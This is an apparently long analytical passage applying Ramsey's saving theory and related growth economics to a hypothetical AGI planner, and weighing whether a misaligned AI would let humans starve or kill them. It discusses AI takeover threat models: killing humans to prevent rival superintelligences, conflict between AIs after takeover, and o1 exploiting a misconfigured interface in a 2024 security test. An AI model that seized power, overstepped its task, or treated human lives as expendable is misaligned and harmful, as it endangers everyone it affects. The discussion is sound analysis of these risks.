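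Keeping Earth habitable could again hinder the build-out once the planner starts to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* estimates that leaving Earth its sunlight would use about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output. An economy growing at a rate of 0.7 a year would make up for that in about a fiftieth of a second (own arithmetic). *If Anyone Builds It* objects that leaving a gap for the sunlight would also take engineering effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so a gap that follows Earth is hard to maintain, and the collectors' infrared radiation would cook the planet unless the builders aimed it elsewhere. The book's main objection is that an AI would need a reason to make this effort, and whether the planner has one depends on what it values.

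Even though the Sun's output is limited, delay also causes a small permanent loss for a planner that eventually wants to use other galaxies. The universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies move forever out of reach. Greenblatt's billionth is an estimate of this loss.

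## How much output to reinvest and how much to consume

Newman's overlord reinvests all output because its objective gives no weight to consumption. A planner that cares how people live has a harder choice, because output they consume this year could instead be reinvested and grow into much more by next year. Economists have had a theory of this choice for almost a century.

### Ramsey's problem

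In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that wealth can raise welfare only up to a maximum level, which he called bliss. A nation that saves more gets close to bliss sooner but lives worse in the meantime.

Ramsey illustrated the trade-off with a family that earns £500 a year, spends £200 and saves £300. Spending £200 gives it 3 units of welfare a year, and bliss would give it 8. If the family saved £1 less, it would reach every later stage 1/300 of a year late and so lose 1/300 of the 5 units it still lacks, or 1/60 of a unit. An extra pound of spending is also worth about 1/60 of a unit, so the family is saving the right amount. Ramsey credited this argument to John Maynard Keynes, and he admitted that the resulting saving rate, 60% of income, was far more than anyone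 would normally suggest.

Ramsey gave future welfare the same weight as present welfare and called discounting "ethically indefensible", but later in his paper he worked out what happens with a discount rate ρ. If ρ is 0.01 per year, welfare 70 years from now counts about half as much as welfare today.

The planner also needs a value for η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more unit to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

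For capital that reproduces at rate g*, a short argument gives the best plan. Suppose the planner takes one unit of consumption from people today and invests it for a year:

- The unit grows by a factor of e^(g*).
- If consumption is growing at rate g, people are richer by then, so each unit is worth only e^(−ηg) as much to them.
- Discounting reduces its value by a further factor of e^(−ρ).

If the three factors multiply to more than 1, the planner should have saved more. If they multiply to less than 1, it should have saved less. Under the best plan they multiply to exactly 1, so g* − ηg − ρ = 0. Consumption and capital then both grow at

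g = (g* − ρ)/η

Capital grows at g* when the planner reinvests everything and at s·g* when it reinvests a share s, so the saving rate is

s = (g* − ρ)/(ηg*)

Output here means what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. Ramsey derived the same saving rate for a community that lives on the interest from its capital.

### The rule at AGI growth rates

With g* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, the rule gives the following (own arithmetic):

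| η | Saving rate s | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.69 | 1.0 year |
| 1.35 | 73% | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| 1.5 | 66% | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 49% | 0.345 | 2.0 years |

World output is around $25,000 per person, of which people consume about $20,000. If the whole economy could grow in this way from the first day, a planner with η = 1.5 would cut consumption to about $8,600 per person. Consumption would return to $20,000 in under two years and reach 100 times its starting level after ten. With η = 2, the planner would cut consumption to $12,700, and it would recover in about 16 months (own arithmetic). Even $8,600 is more than six times the poverty line of $1,350. Such a planner builds capacity very quickly, but it does this to raise consumption and has no reason to let anyone starve.

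The saving rate depends little on how fast capital reproduces. With η = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the planner saves 40% of output when g* is 0.05 and 49% when it is 0.7 (own arithmetic). If ρ is zero, s is 1/η and does not depend on g*, a result Ramsey found paradoxical. Faster growth makes each unit saved yield more, but it also makes the people who receive the yield richer, so they benefit less from each extra unit, and in that case the two effects cancel.

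η therefore matters more than anything else in the rule. Binder uses the rule in *The AI Industrial Explosion* and cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2. Among more than 200 economists who answered a survey he cites, the most common value was 1 and the average was 1.35. Between those two values, the saving rate falls from 99% to 73%. All of this evidence comes from people whose incomes grow by a few per cent a year, so it says little about how much they would value a hundredfold increase.

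In his own illustration, Binder assumes maximum growth rates of 0.59 and 0.95 and gets actual growth rates of 0.32 and 0.57, so the economy doubles in about 2.2 or 1.2 years. These results correspond to an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.10 (own arithmetic). That is a high discount rate, but Binder thinks rapid AI-driven growth may be dangerous enough to justify it. He also doubts that Ramsey's framework is the right model of saving in an economy changing so fast.

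Growth would be slower than the rule suggests for the first few years because the economy would still be changing over from today's mix of industries. Binder finds that energy output takes 4.3 years to double if factories run around the clock, the saving rate is 50% and construction delays last half a year. The second doubling takes another 2.3 years, close to the two years in the table for η = 2.

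Ramsey's objection to discounting did not persuade everyone. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that planners should first find out what an objective would lead them to do. In an economy that can accumulate capital, a higher discount rate ρ means that people consume more now and later generations never get as rich. Koopmans called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." He found a harsher result in an economy that lives on a resource it can't replace. Discounting gives more of the resource to earlier generations, so it runs out sooner and some people who could have lived never do.

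### Setting aside enough to live on

Ramsey's rule has no survival minimum, so in a poor enough economy a planner following it could give people less than they need to stay alive. The usual fix is to count only consumption above the yearly cost C toward welfare. The planner then reserves C/g* of capital, enough to cover C forever, and applies the rule to the rest.

Supporting 8 billion people at the poverty line costs $10.8 trillion a year. With g* = 0.7, about $15 trillion of capital would produce that much, which is less than a third of America's fixed assets. If capital yielded only 5% a year, it would take $216 trillion (own arithmetic). Fast growth makes a permanent guarantee of survival much cheaper to fund.

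The reserved share of capital equals φ, the share of the economy's initial growth that people use up. For the world at the poverty line, φ was about 0.05. With η = 2, the planner would reserve 5% of its capital, and total saving would start at 47% of output instead of 49%. If the planner treated today's American living standard as the minimum, φ would be 0.78 and saving would start at 11%. Capital would then take about five years to double, compared with 2.4 years if living standards stayed constant. The saving rate would rise towards 49% as the reserve became a smaller share of total capital (own arithmetic).

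If the planner starts with less capital than C/g*, no saving rule can keep everybody alive on what capital produces. If it starts 9% short, for example, giving people only the minimum still uses up some of the capital. This reduces the next year's output, and the capital runs out in about 3.4 years (own arithmetic). The world economy is far from this position today, but a war or a much higher minimum could put it there.

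The repair also assumes part of the answer, because it requires the planner to feed a given number of people. C would be smaller if there were fewer of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* points out that Ramsey took population as given. His theory can therefore be used to work out how well people should live, but not how many there should be.

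### A planner that wants only capital

Newman's overlord gains nothing from human consumption. Even with only a year left in its plan, each unit people consume reduces its final capital by two units, so it reinvests all output (s = 1) throughout.

The planner still has to decide what to build. Binder put steelworks before chips because of the turnpike theorem, which Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958 and Lionel McKenzie treated more generally in 1976. A turnpike is an American toll motorway. On a long journey, it is worth driving to the motorway even if it is out of the way, and leaving it only near the destination.

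Suppose the overlord wants chips. Its machines can make either more machines, at 0.7 a year each, or chips, which don't reproduce. A new machine is worth building as long as it has time to make more chips than its construction displaced. That holds until about 1.4 years (1/0.7) before the end of the plan, so the overlord makes only machines until then and only chips afterwards. The chip-making phase lasts about 1.4 years however long the plan is, which is 14% of a ten-year plan and 1.4% of a hundred-year plan (own arithmetic).

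The same calculation applies to food. A planner that wanted to maximise the total amount people ate over a century, and didn't care when they ate it, would feed them nothing for more than 98 years and everything in the last 1.4. Everyone would have starved before then. Valuing consumption isn't enough to keep people alive unless the planner also cares when it happens or must meet a survival minimum.

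### Why it can always pay to wait

The problem is worse if such a planner has no final date, because Ramsey's rule breaks down when ρ = 0 and η is 1 or less. At η = 1 the planner would have to save all output for ever, and below 1 it would have to save more than the economy produces.

When η = 0.5, welfare rises with the square root of consumption. Putting off a feast for a year doubles its size and so makes it about 1.4 times as enjoyable. The planner should therefore wait a year, but it will face the same choice next year. At η = 1 the gain comes more slowly. If the planner lets people consume 1% of output instead of 2%, they are worse off for 99 years and better off every year after that (own arithmetic). With no discounting, the later years always outweigh the first 99, and the same reasoning then favours 0.5% over 1%. There is no best plan, because a smaller positive share is always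 better, yet consuming nothing for ever is the worst plan of all.

The economist Pavel Potužák describes the same outcome for saving without time preference, in which present consumption falls to a negligible level and all income is deferred to the infinite future. If people need a minimum amount of consumption to survive, consumption falls only to that minimum. People would then live at bare subsistence forever, in an economy that doubled every year.

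Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found a related problem. In his model, capital has diminishing returns, so the economy can't grow without limit for a fixed population, but the population grows forever. If every person counts equally, a period of high consumption does more good when more people share it, and there will always be more people later. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains how this leads the planner to keep saving for a period of high consumption that never comes, which Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

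Koopmans concluded that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought." If the population grows indefinitely, the planner can't give equal weight to everyone who will ever live, even if doing so seems fair. Fisher disagreed in the discussion afterwards, preferring to keep the principle of equal weight and drop the infinite horizon.

Shiell proposes ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls. The planner would then have no reason to save for a burst of consumption that uses up capital, because consumption would have to fall afterward. This works in Koopmans's economy, where consumption per person has a maximum sustainable level. There is no such maximum when capital reproduces at a constant rate g*. By waiting another year, the planner could permanently consume twice as much, so it would still have a reason to wait.

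### Three ways to stop waiting

Fisher's finite horizon does produce a best plan, but an unattractive one, because it depends on an arbitrary end date. Koopmans considered a planner with a horizon of one century and a population that grows by 3% a year. The best plan concentrates consumption towards the end of the century and runs the capital stock down to zero. Moving the end date by ten years would shift the surge in consumption by ten years.

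A physical limit on growth is a better reply than an end date chosen by the planner, because it is a fact about the world. In the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Dorfman objected that Koopmans had left out land and the wearing out of capital. If the model included them, an economy could reach a point where extra capital was no longer worth maintaining, which might remove some of the trouble with infinite horizons. Koopmans agreed that leaving them out had simplified matters a great deal.

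Ramsey's original rule requires a bliss level, and a ceiling on output provides one. With ρ = 0 and η = 1, there is no best plan without a ceiling. If output can never exceed 1,000 times today's level, the planner consumes about 10% of output at the start and a growing share as it approaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times today's output, it starts at 5.7%. At today's world output, these shares are about $2,400 and $1,400 per person per year (own arithmetic), so people would start just above the poverty line even with the higher ceiling. But a planner with η = 0, which values every unit of consumption equally, would still save everything until it reached the ceiling.

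The third reply is that a catastrophe could end everything in any given year, so the planner might not live to enjoy its savings. In the saving rule, this yearly risk is added to ρ, and a 10% risk adds 0.105. With g* = 0.7 and an ordinary discount rate of 0.01, the saving rate falls from 66% to 56% if η is 1.5 and from 49% to 42% if η is 2. The economy still doubles every 1.8 years in the first case and every 2.4 years in the second (own arithmetic). A risk that would probably end civilisation within a decade therefore shifts only 7 to 10% of output from investment to consumption.

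At η = 1, any such risk is enough for a best plan to exist. Below 1, ρ has to exceed (1 − η)g*, which requires a yearly risk of about 30% at η = 0.5 and about 50% at η = 0 (own arithmetic). A planner with η near 0, which values consumption almost in proportion to its amount, could therefore expect the world to end within a few years and still feed people as little as possible.

The catastrophe also has to end everything for the risk to reduce saving. Ramsey regarded wars and earthquakes as the most serious thing his theory neglected, because they destroy capital. Survivors of such a disaster are poorer and need what remains more. With η = 2, a 10% yearly risk of losing half of all capital would raise the saving rate from 49% to 57% (own calculation), so such a risk speeds up the build-out. The prospect of new technology can act like the risk of a catastrophe that ends everything. Koopmans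 described a model by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in which an invention arrives at an unknown date and may make all existing capital worthless. Until it arrives, that uncertainty has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that people who gave the future full weight could get trapped in endless saving. He argues that the real difficulty is that nobody can foresee when the world will end. That seems right about the practical problem, since a planner that knew the date would know when to consume what it had saved. But a planner that is unsure of the date may still leave people poor for a very long time.

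### Who would buy it all?

A reader of Binder's series asked why limits on consumption don't rule out such growth, and who would buy a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Another reader replied that automated factories could spread across an alien planet whether or not the local animals wanted their products.

The second reader is right about the overlord. Steelworks need machine tools, machine-tool plants need steel, and both need power stations, so the industries in the fastest-growing economy buy one another's output.

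The objection is stronger against a planner that grows the economy for people's sake. If people gained nothing more from consumption beyond 100 times its starting level, a planner with η = 1.5 would reach that limit, Ramsey's "bliss", after about ten years (own arithmetic). It would then have no reason to keep building unless it also counted new people or digital minds as consumers.

In a market, growth could continue for other reasons. Binder's readers mentioned arms races and grand religious or ideological projects, which have no obvious limit. The reader who raised the objection replied that these are special scenarios, not the normal continuation of today's economy. That may be true, but an arms race is plausible if one country can double its industry every year.

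### When rivals save more

In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one saves everything and the other saves half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore save far more than would be optimal given its own ρ and η.

Ramsey found that differences in patience could have a similar effect without any threat of war. He imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. Eventually, the families with discount rates below the interest rate enjoy bliss, while all the others live at subsistence.

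How far a country falls behind depends on how much it consumes. With g* = 0.7, a country that follows Ramsey's rule with η = 2 has about a thirty-fifth as much capital after ten years as a rival that consumes nothing, and the gap keeps widening. A country that keeps everyone at the poverty line and reinvests the rest has about 95% as much capital as that rival, and that percentage holds steady (own arithmetic). Rivalry would put far more pressure on rising living standards than on survival. A government in a close race could promise its people enough to eat without losing much military strength, but it could not also promise that they would get richer as fast as the economy grew.

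## Whose welfare the planner counts

Keeping everyone alive at the poverty line would delay the build-out by about four weeks. That delay is reason enough for Newman's overlord to let people die if their work doesn't cover their upkeep. Planners with other objectives would have to decide how much a four-week delay matters, and their answers would vary enormously.

### Output as an end in itself

A planner that cared only about output would have no obvious quantity to maximise. Economists add up steel, chips and haircuts by their prices, which ultimately depend on what consumers will pay. Without consumers, the planner can't say whether a tonne of steel counts for more than a box of chips. It can postpone this problem while it grows at g*, because every good in the fastest-growing mix increases at the same rate. But once it stops reinvesting, it needs a specific goal. The overlord seems to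 want compute, which is a strange goal for a person to have if nobody benefits from the computing.

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might still want the Sun's whole output. Yudkowsky argues that companies reward persistence by training AIs on harder and harder problems. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which in a 2024 security test had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, launched a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. But o1 was persisting at a task that people gave it, which is very different from wanting all of the Sun's output.

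He argues more generally that an AI might have a hundred separate wants, and if just one of them had no upper limit, the AI would always gain a little from more energy. An AI with modest wants could also build a greedier successor to make sure those wants were satisfied. This is plausible for some AIs, but it doesn't show how common such AIs would be.

Rivalry could have the same effect on governments or AIs with other goals. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano says he thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, because a lead of a few days can win one side a much larger share of everything.

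Firms could drift towards maximum growth without anybody choosing it. If firms that reinvest all their profits start with 1% of capital, and all other firms pay out half of theirs, then with g* = 0.7 the first group owns half of all capital after about 13 years (own arithmetic). But this selection works against owners who spend a fixed share of their profits, and much less against those who spend a fixed amount, such as the cost of keeping some people fed.

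### How much weight keeps people alive

Suppose the planner wants as much capital as possible in year T but also puts some value on human lives. Let w be the amount of final capital it would give up for one person to live one more year. Supporting N people until year T costs it C·(e^(g*T) − 1)/g* of final capital and provides N·T years of life. Ignoring the value of their work, it supports them if

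w > (C/N)·(e^(g*T) − 1)/(g*T)

With g* = 0.7 and upkeep of $1,350 a year, the required weight is as follows (own arithmetic):

| Horizon T | What one unit invested now becomes | Final capital the planner must be willing to give up for a year of one person's life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,100 | $211,000 |
| 20 years | 1.2 million | $116 million |
| 30 years | 1.3 billion | $85 billion |

A planner that valued a year of life at $1 million, which would seem generous today, would keep everyone alive if its horizon were ten years but let everyone starve if it were twenty. A small fixed weight on human life is therefore not enough to keep people alive while growth continues. However, supporting the world at the poverty line reduces the planner's final capital by the same share in every row, about 5%, because φ is about 0.05.

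Growth at this rate can't last much longer than the period the table covers, because energy use growing at 0.7 a year would reach the Sun's whole output in 44 years (own arithmetic). Once growth reaches a ceiling, the planner has nothing left to invest in, so spending $1,350 on food means giving up only $1,350 of other things it wanted. If the ceiling is the Sun's output, the upkeep is negligible, and the main loss is the four-week delay, which is less than a ten-millionth of a million-year future (own arithmetic).

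If the planner looks further ahead, past the end of growth, keeping people alive therefore takes a smaller share of everything it will ever have. In the emails, compounding seemed to imply nearly the opposite. A planner would need persuading to keep people alive if it cared about some particular date in the middle of the build-out, for example because it expected a war then.

Discounting also increases the loss from delay. With ρ = 0.01, a planner that reaches the ceiling four weeks late loses about 0.07% of the value of everything that follows. That is some 10,000 times the share lost by a planner with a million-year horizon and no discounting (own arithmetic). In Redwood Research's notes, Ryan Greenblatt warns that a slight concern for people might not save them from an "impatient" AI, to which a month's delay matters much more than one part in a million. With ρ = 0.01, a planner loses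 about 800 parts in a million from a month's delay, so even an ordinary economic planner is impatient by this standard. Greenblatt adds that most impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

### Yudkowsky's sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay argues against the claim that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Sparing Earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily give.

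People can't count on earning the sunlight either. Yudkowsky compares this with trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Even if the biscuit were worth more than $77 to him, he could buy one for much less elsewhere. To earn $77 of sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AIs want than the AIs could produce with it themselves. The overlord applied the same test to its workers, with food in place of sunlight.

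The argument is valid for a planner with w = 0, because such a planner would not give up even a small amount of resources for no benefit. But it does not show that an AI would have w = 0. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on something "if he wanted to", and that an AI could easily keep everybody alive if it wanted to. He believes it won't, but says that showing this takes a separate argument.

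Most of the replies therefore dispute whether the weight would be zero. In the discussion under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the forum version of the essay, one reader estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That share of his $170 billion is more than a million times the share Earth would need (own arithmetic). Another reader objected that Arnault chose the causes he gives to, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that nothing distinguishes humans from the other things an AI might support.

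A third suggested a different comparison, in which you own a company that earns $77 a year. Arnault takes it over, expands it until it earns $170 billion, and you ask him to keep paying you $77 so that you don't starve. This fits the planner's choice better, since people already live on Earth and would only be asking to stay. The comparison makes the request more sympathetic, but granting the request would still take as many resources, so it helps only with a planner that has some sympathy.

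Christiano thinks that many AIs would care at least a little about humans. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people readily spend more than that on the environment, on strangers and on gods they don't believe in. He argues that preferences form in messy ways, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Carl Shulman agreed with nearly all of this.

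Nate Soares, who wrote the essay they were discussing, replied that making an AI care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. That slight concern would have to last as the AI became far more capable and reflected on its values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but it might then build an improved imitation and discard the real humans.

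People also disagree about what "caring a little" means. A reader of Redwood Research's notes observed that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Similarly, an AI might like humans and still prefer whatever else it could make from the same resources. Greenblatt answered that he meant being willing to give up a billionth of everything, however much that is.

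Four weeks of the Sun's output equals the energy humanity would use in 1.5 trillion years at today's rate (own arithmetic). A planner that weighs resources as shares of the total would readily give this up for people, while one that compares absolute amounts would do so only if it valued people extremely highly. People often think in shares, and give more as they get richer, but critics in the same discussion doubted that a highly capable AI would do the same.

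Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 85% that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would give it something in return. He expected about half of all people to die after a takeover, and put the chance of extinction at 25%. In a later comment, he was somewhat more pessimistic about deaths from industrial growth. These numbers are his guesses, and nobody can measure how much a future AI would care about humans.

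If a preference that makes up a billionth of what an AI cares about is enough for it to save people, an equally small preference for harming them is also enough, because acting on either takes few of its resources. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asked why an AI with a faint respect for weaker beings shouldn't also have an equally faint taste for its enemies' suffering.

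### When ownership sets the weights

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market reaches the same result as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Nobody chooses the weights, which depend on what people own. If everyone has the same tastes, a person's weight is proportional to their consumption raised to the power η. Someone who consumes 100 times as much as their neighbour therefore counts 100 times as much if η is 1, and 10,000 times as much if η is 2 (own arithmetic).

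A person who has no assets and whose work nobody will pay for has a weight of zero. Smith's example of one person who owns everything while the rest starve is the extreme case, since the owner has all the weight.

Market outcomes can differ from what a planner would choose when nobody owns something valuable. No one owns the climate, so a firm that heats the planet doesn't pay the people it harms. Even if every owner wanted Earth to stay habitable, their factories could together make it too hot to live on.

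People who do own something can buy food however low their wage is, but a small difference in wealth when wages collapsed could decide who lived. If capital earned 70% a year and prices stayed the same, about $1,930 would pay for life at the poverty line, $1,350 a year, forever. Someone who started with $1,500 would run out after a little over two years, while someone who started with $2,500 could live on the same amount, reinvest the rest and have about $630,000 after ten years (own arithmetic).

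Barnett and colleagues expect most people to have assets or welfare payments to live on. Most families already own some assets, such as a pension or a house, and over the past century rich countries have raised welfare spending from single digits to between 15% and 35% of GDP. They compare humanity's position with that of Qatar's citizens, who are about 6% of the workforce and live very well off the country's wealth. They calculate that if automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

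Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing might starve, but they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. It looks much larger for everyone else, because a welfare state pays its own citizens, and the machines and the tax revenue may be in another country. Barnett and colleagues also run a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the optimistic answer.

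Smith proposed nationalising natural resources and sharing out the income, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does with part of the state's oil money. He told Newman by email that this would be easier than taking AI itself into collective ownership and would have the same result in the long run. If land becomes the scarce input, a dividend from rents would also rise with them, while a fixed dollar payment would buy less food. Farms and pastures cover about 6,000 square metres per person, and an equal share of the rent on them would always be enough to lease that much (own arithmetic).

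### Holding on to the assets

All of this income depends on somebody enforcing the claim to it. Governments have protected property and paid pensions while they needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. With AGI, machines could provide all of that. Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich can't block redistribution, because rich countries already redistribute so much despite wealthy people's objections. The evidence is real, but it comes from a period when ordinary people could strike and no government could do without them.

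The comparison with Qatar has the same weakness. Qataris control the police and the courts, and they can send migrant workers home. After full automation, AIs would be the police, so the arrangement would last only as long as the AIs, or whoever commanded them, kept to it.

Even if nobody used force, people might lose what they own. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs. A dog could hardly make a trade without losing everything, and nobody could confirm that it had agreed. The reader suggested a universal basic income, so that losses from being cheated wouldn't be permanent. That would protect people from bad bargains, but only as long as someone kept paying it.

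Yudkowsky uses a historical example to show why a stronger party might use force instead of trading. Europeans who reached the Americas could have left Native Americans their land and traded with them, but the land was often worth more than the trade. Weak owners are therefore safest when their property is hardly worth taking. Humans would be safer once industry has moved into space, and in most danger in the first few years after AGI, when farmland and power plants are among the most valuable assets.

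### What four weeks cost in future lives

A planner might reject output and ownership as objectives and instead count everyone's welfare equally, including that of people who don't exist yet. This can make the four weeks seem too great a sacrifice, even though the objective sounds like the kindest so far.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives are lost when such a planner delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. If each supported 10^10 people, every second of delay would lose more than 10^13 possible lives. Running minds on computers instead would raise the loss to about 10^29 lives a second, assuming 10^42 operations per second from each star and 10^17 for each brain.

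Four weeks is about 2.4 million seconds, so on the lower figure, supporting today's 8 billion people would mean losing more than 2 × 10^19 future lives, or about 3 billion for each person saved (own arithmetic). A planner that counted all lives equally and considered only speed would abandon everyone now alive.

Bostrom instead concluded that reducing risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of the future, while a disaster that stopped people from ever settling them would waste all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, avoiding a four-week delay justifies an added risk of less than 1 in 10 billion (own arithmetic). If killing everyone raised the chance of failure by even that much, perhaps because people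 fought back or because nobody remained to notice that the AI had gone wrong, the planner should keep people alive.

But the argument reverses if people themselves are the danger. Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Shulman replies that several superintelligent AI guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding that human. Guards would make the risk small, but a planner that reacts to risks of 1 in 10 billion would need a guarantee that the risk was even smaller than that. People who relied on such a planner would depend on a very uncertain calculation.

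### Why new minds remove the protection

An extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare the richer they are. If η is 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much to someone living on $1,350 a year as to someone living on $135,000 (own arithmetic). A planner that shares output among a fixed number of people will therefore give to the poor long before it gives more to the rich.

Digital minds, meaning software with its own experiences and interests, remove this protection. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computers can copy such a mind as quickly as hardware becomes available. The planner can therefore use extra output to create new minds instead of giving more to minds that already have plenty, and the billionth mind may enjoy its life as much as the first. Total welfare then rises in proportion to output, as it would if η were zero.

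An existing human then has to compete with digital minds on price. At the prices used earlier for the overlord's server, a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second costs about $3,200 a year to run day and night. This is more than twice the poverty line, so a human living at that line would be cheaper for now. But an American's yearly consumption of $70,000 would pay for 22 such minds (own arithmetic). Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware costs to fall far below the cost of a human body. They imagine the energy that keeps one person alive for a month running ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.

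They call a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than a human could a "super-beneficiary". The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined such a creature, which he called a utility monster, to embarrass utilitarians. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways to build one:

- A digital mind could run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so live through thousands of years in one. Extra hardware would buy it more life at a nearly constant price, at least until speeds approached physical limits.
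- It could feel much more pleasure. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it nearly as much.
- It could have wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

The wish for fourteen stars seems to give more reason to doubt that satisfying wants is all that matters than to build such minds. The other two are harder to dismiss if software can have experiences.

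*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes the original paper for conflating the claim that a single digital mind could benefit more than any human with the claim that digital minds would outnumber humans. The distinction matters to anyone who doubts that many small benefits can add up to outweigh one person's life. Such a person could reject the argument based on numbers, but would still have to address the case of a single digital mind with an enormous stake.

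A planner that wanted as many happy digital minds as possible would still make few at first, because it would do better to reinvest everything until growth slowed. A planner that wanted only chips would do the same, so someone watching the build-out couldn't tell from the factories whether the planner counted everyone's welfare or no one's.

### Reasons to spare people anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody, and people whom the planner never creates lose nothing. The planner would therefore leave out the 10^13 lives a second and count only the effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. Letting those people die would be about the worst thing it could do. Bostrom adds that the planner might still want fast growth, since new medicine could keep today's people alive to enjoy what follows. However, the view gives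 the planner little reason to preserve humanity in the long run. If today's people didn't mind, the planner could let them live out their lives comfortably and have no successors.

Unlike a weight on human welfare, a right not to be killed rules out killing people no matter how much killing them would produce. But it doesn't entitle them to food. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if nobody violates any rights, digital minds could have stronger claims to public aid and natural resources, which would leave less for humans.

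A right against being killed restrains a planner more than it restrains a market. People already feed themselves from existing farms, so a planner could starve them only by taking the farms away, which makes letting them starve closer to killing them. In a market, people can starve without anyone taking anything from them, because rents can rise above what they can pay.

If digital minds have rights too, a planner can't use them to justify endless expansion. Companies now delete old software when a better version arrives, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that the same practice could give digital minds very short lives. If the planner isn't allowed to delete minds, it has to support each one for as long as it could live, so it has to limit how many it creates.

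The planner may also be unsure which of these views is right. Suppose it gives 90% credence to maximising total welfare and 10% to never letting existing people die, and measures each loss as a share of the best possible outcome under that view. Reserving 1% of output to keep humans alive has an expected loss of 0.9%, and abandoning them has an expected loss of 10%. The reserve is better whenever the planner gives more than about 1% credence to the second view (own arithmetic). *Super-beneficiaries*, a wiki article, also mentions hedging against moral error as a reason not to give digital minds everything.

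This result depends largely on counting in shares, as it did for an AI that cares a little. If the planner instead put both views on a single scale of lives, the 2 × 10^19 future lives would outweigh 8 billion people at almost any credence in the view that counts them. Philosophers have no agreed method for comparing such views. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* also notes that uncertainty gives some reason to create happy digital minds, because some reasonable views count this as good and others as neutral. A planner that hedges would therefore put some resources into keeping humans alive and some into creating digital minds.

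Extinction can't be undone, which strengthens the case for hedging, because a planner that spares people can still change its mind later. By the time it had learned more, it would have almost nothing to gain by killing them. Once the economy was 100 times larger, ending their poverty-line support would bring its growth forward by only about six hours (own arithmetic).

A compromise could then give humans 1% of output and leave digital minds the other 99%. In an economy 1,000 times today's size, that 1% would give each of 8 billion people $250,000 a year, more than three times what the average American consumes now. But if the human population grew by 2% a year and the economy had stopped growing, each person's share would fall to the poverty line in about 260 years (own arithmetic). To keep humans well off on a small fixed share, the planner would have to limit the number of humans as well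 as the number of digital minds.
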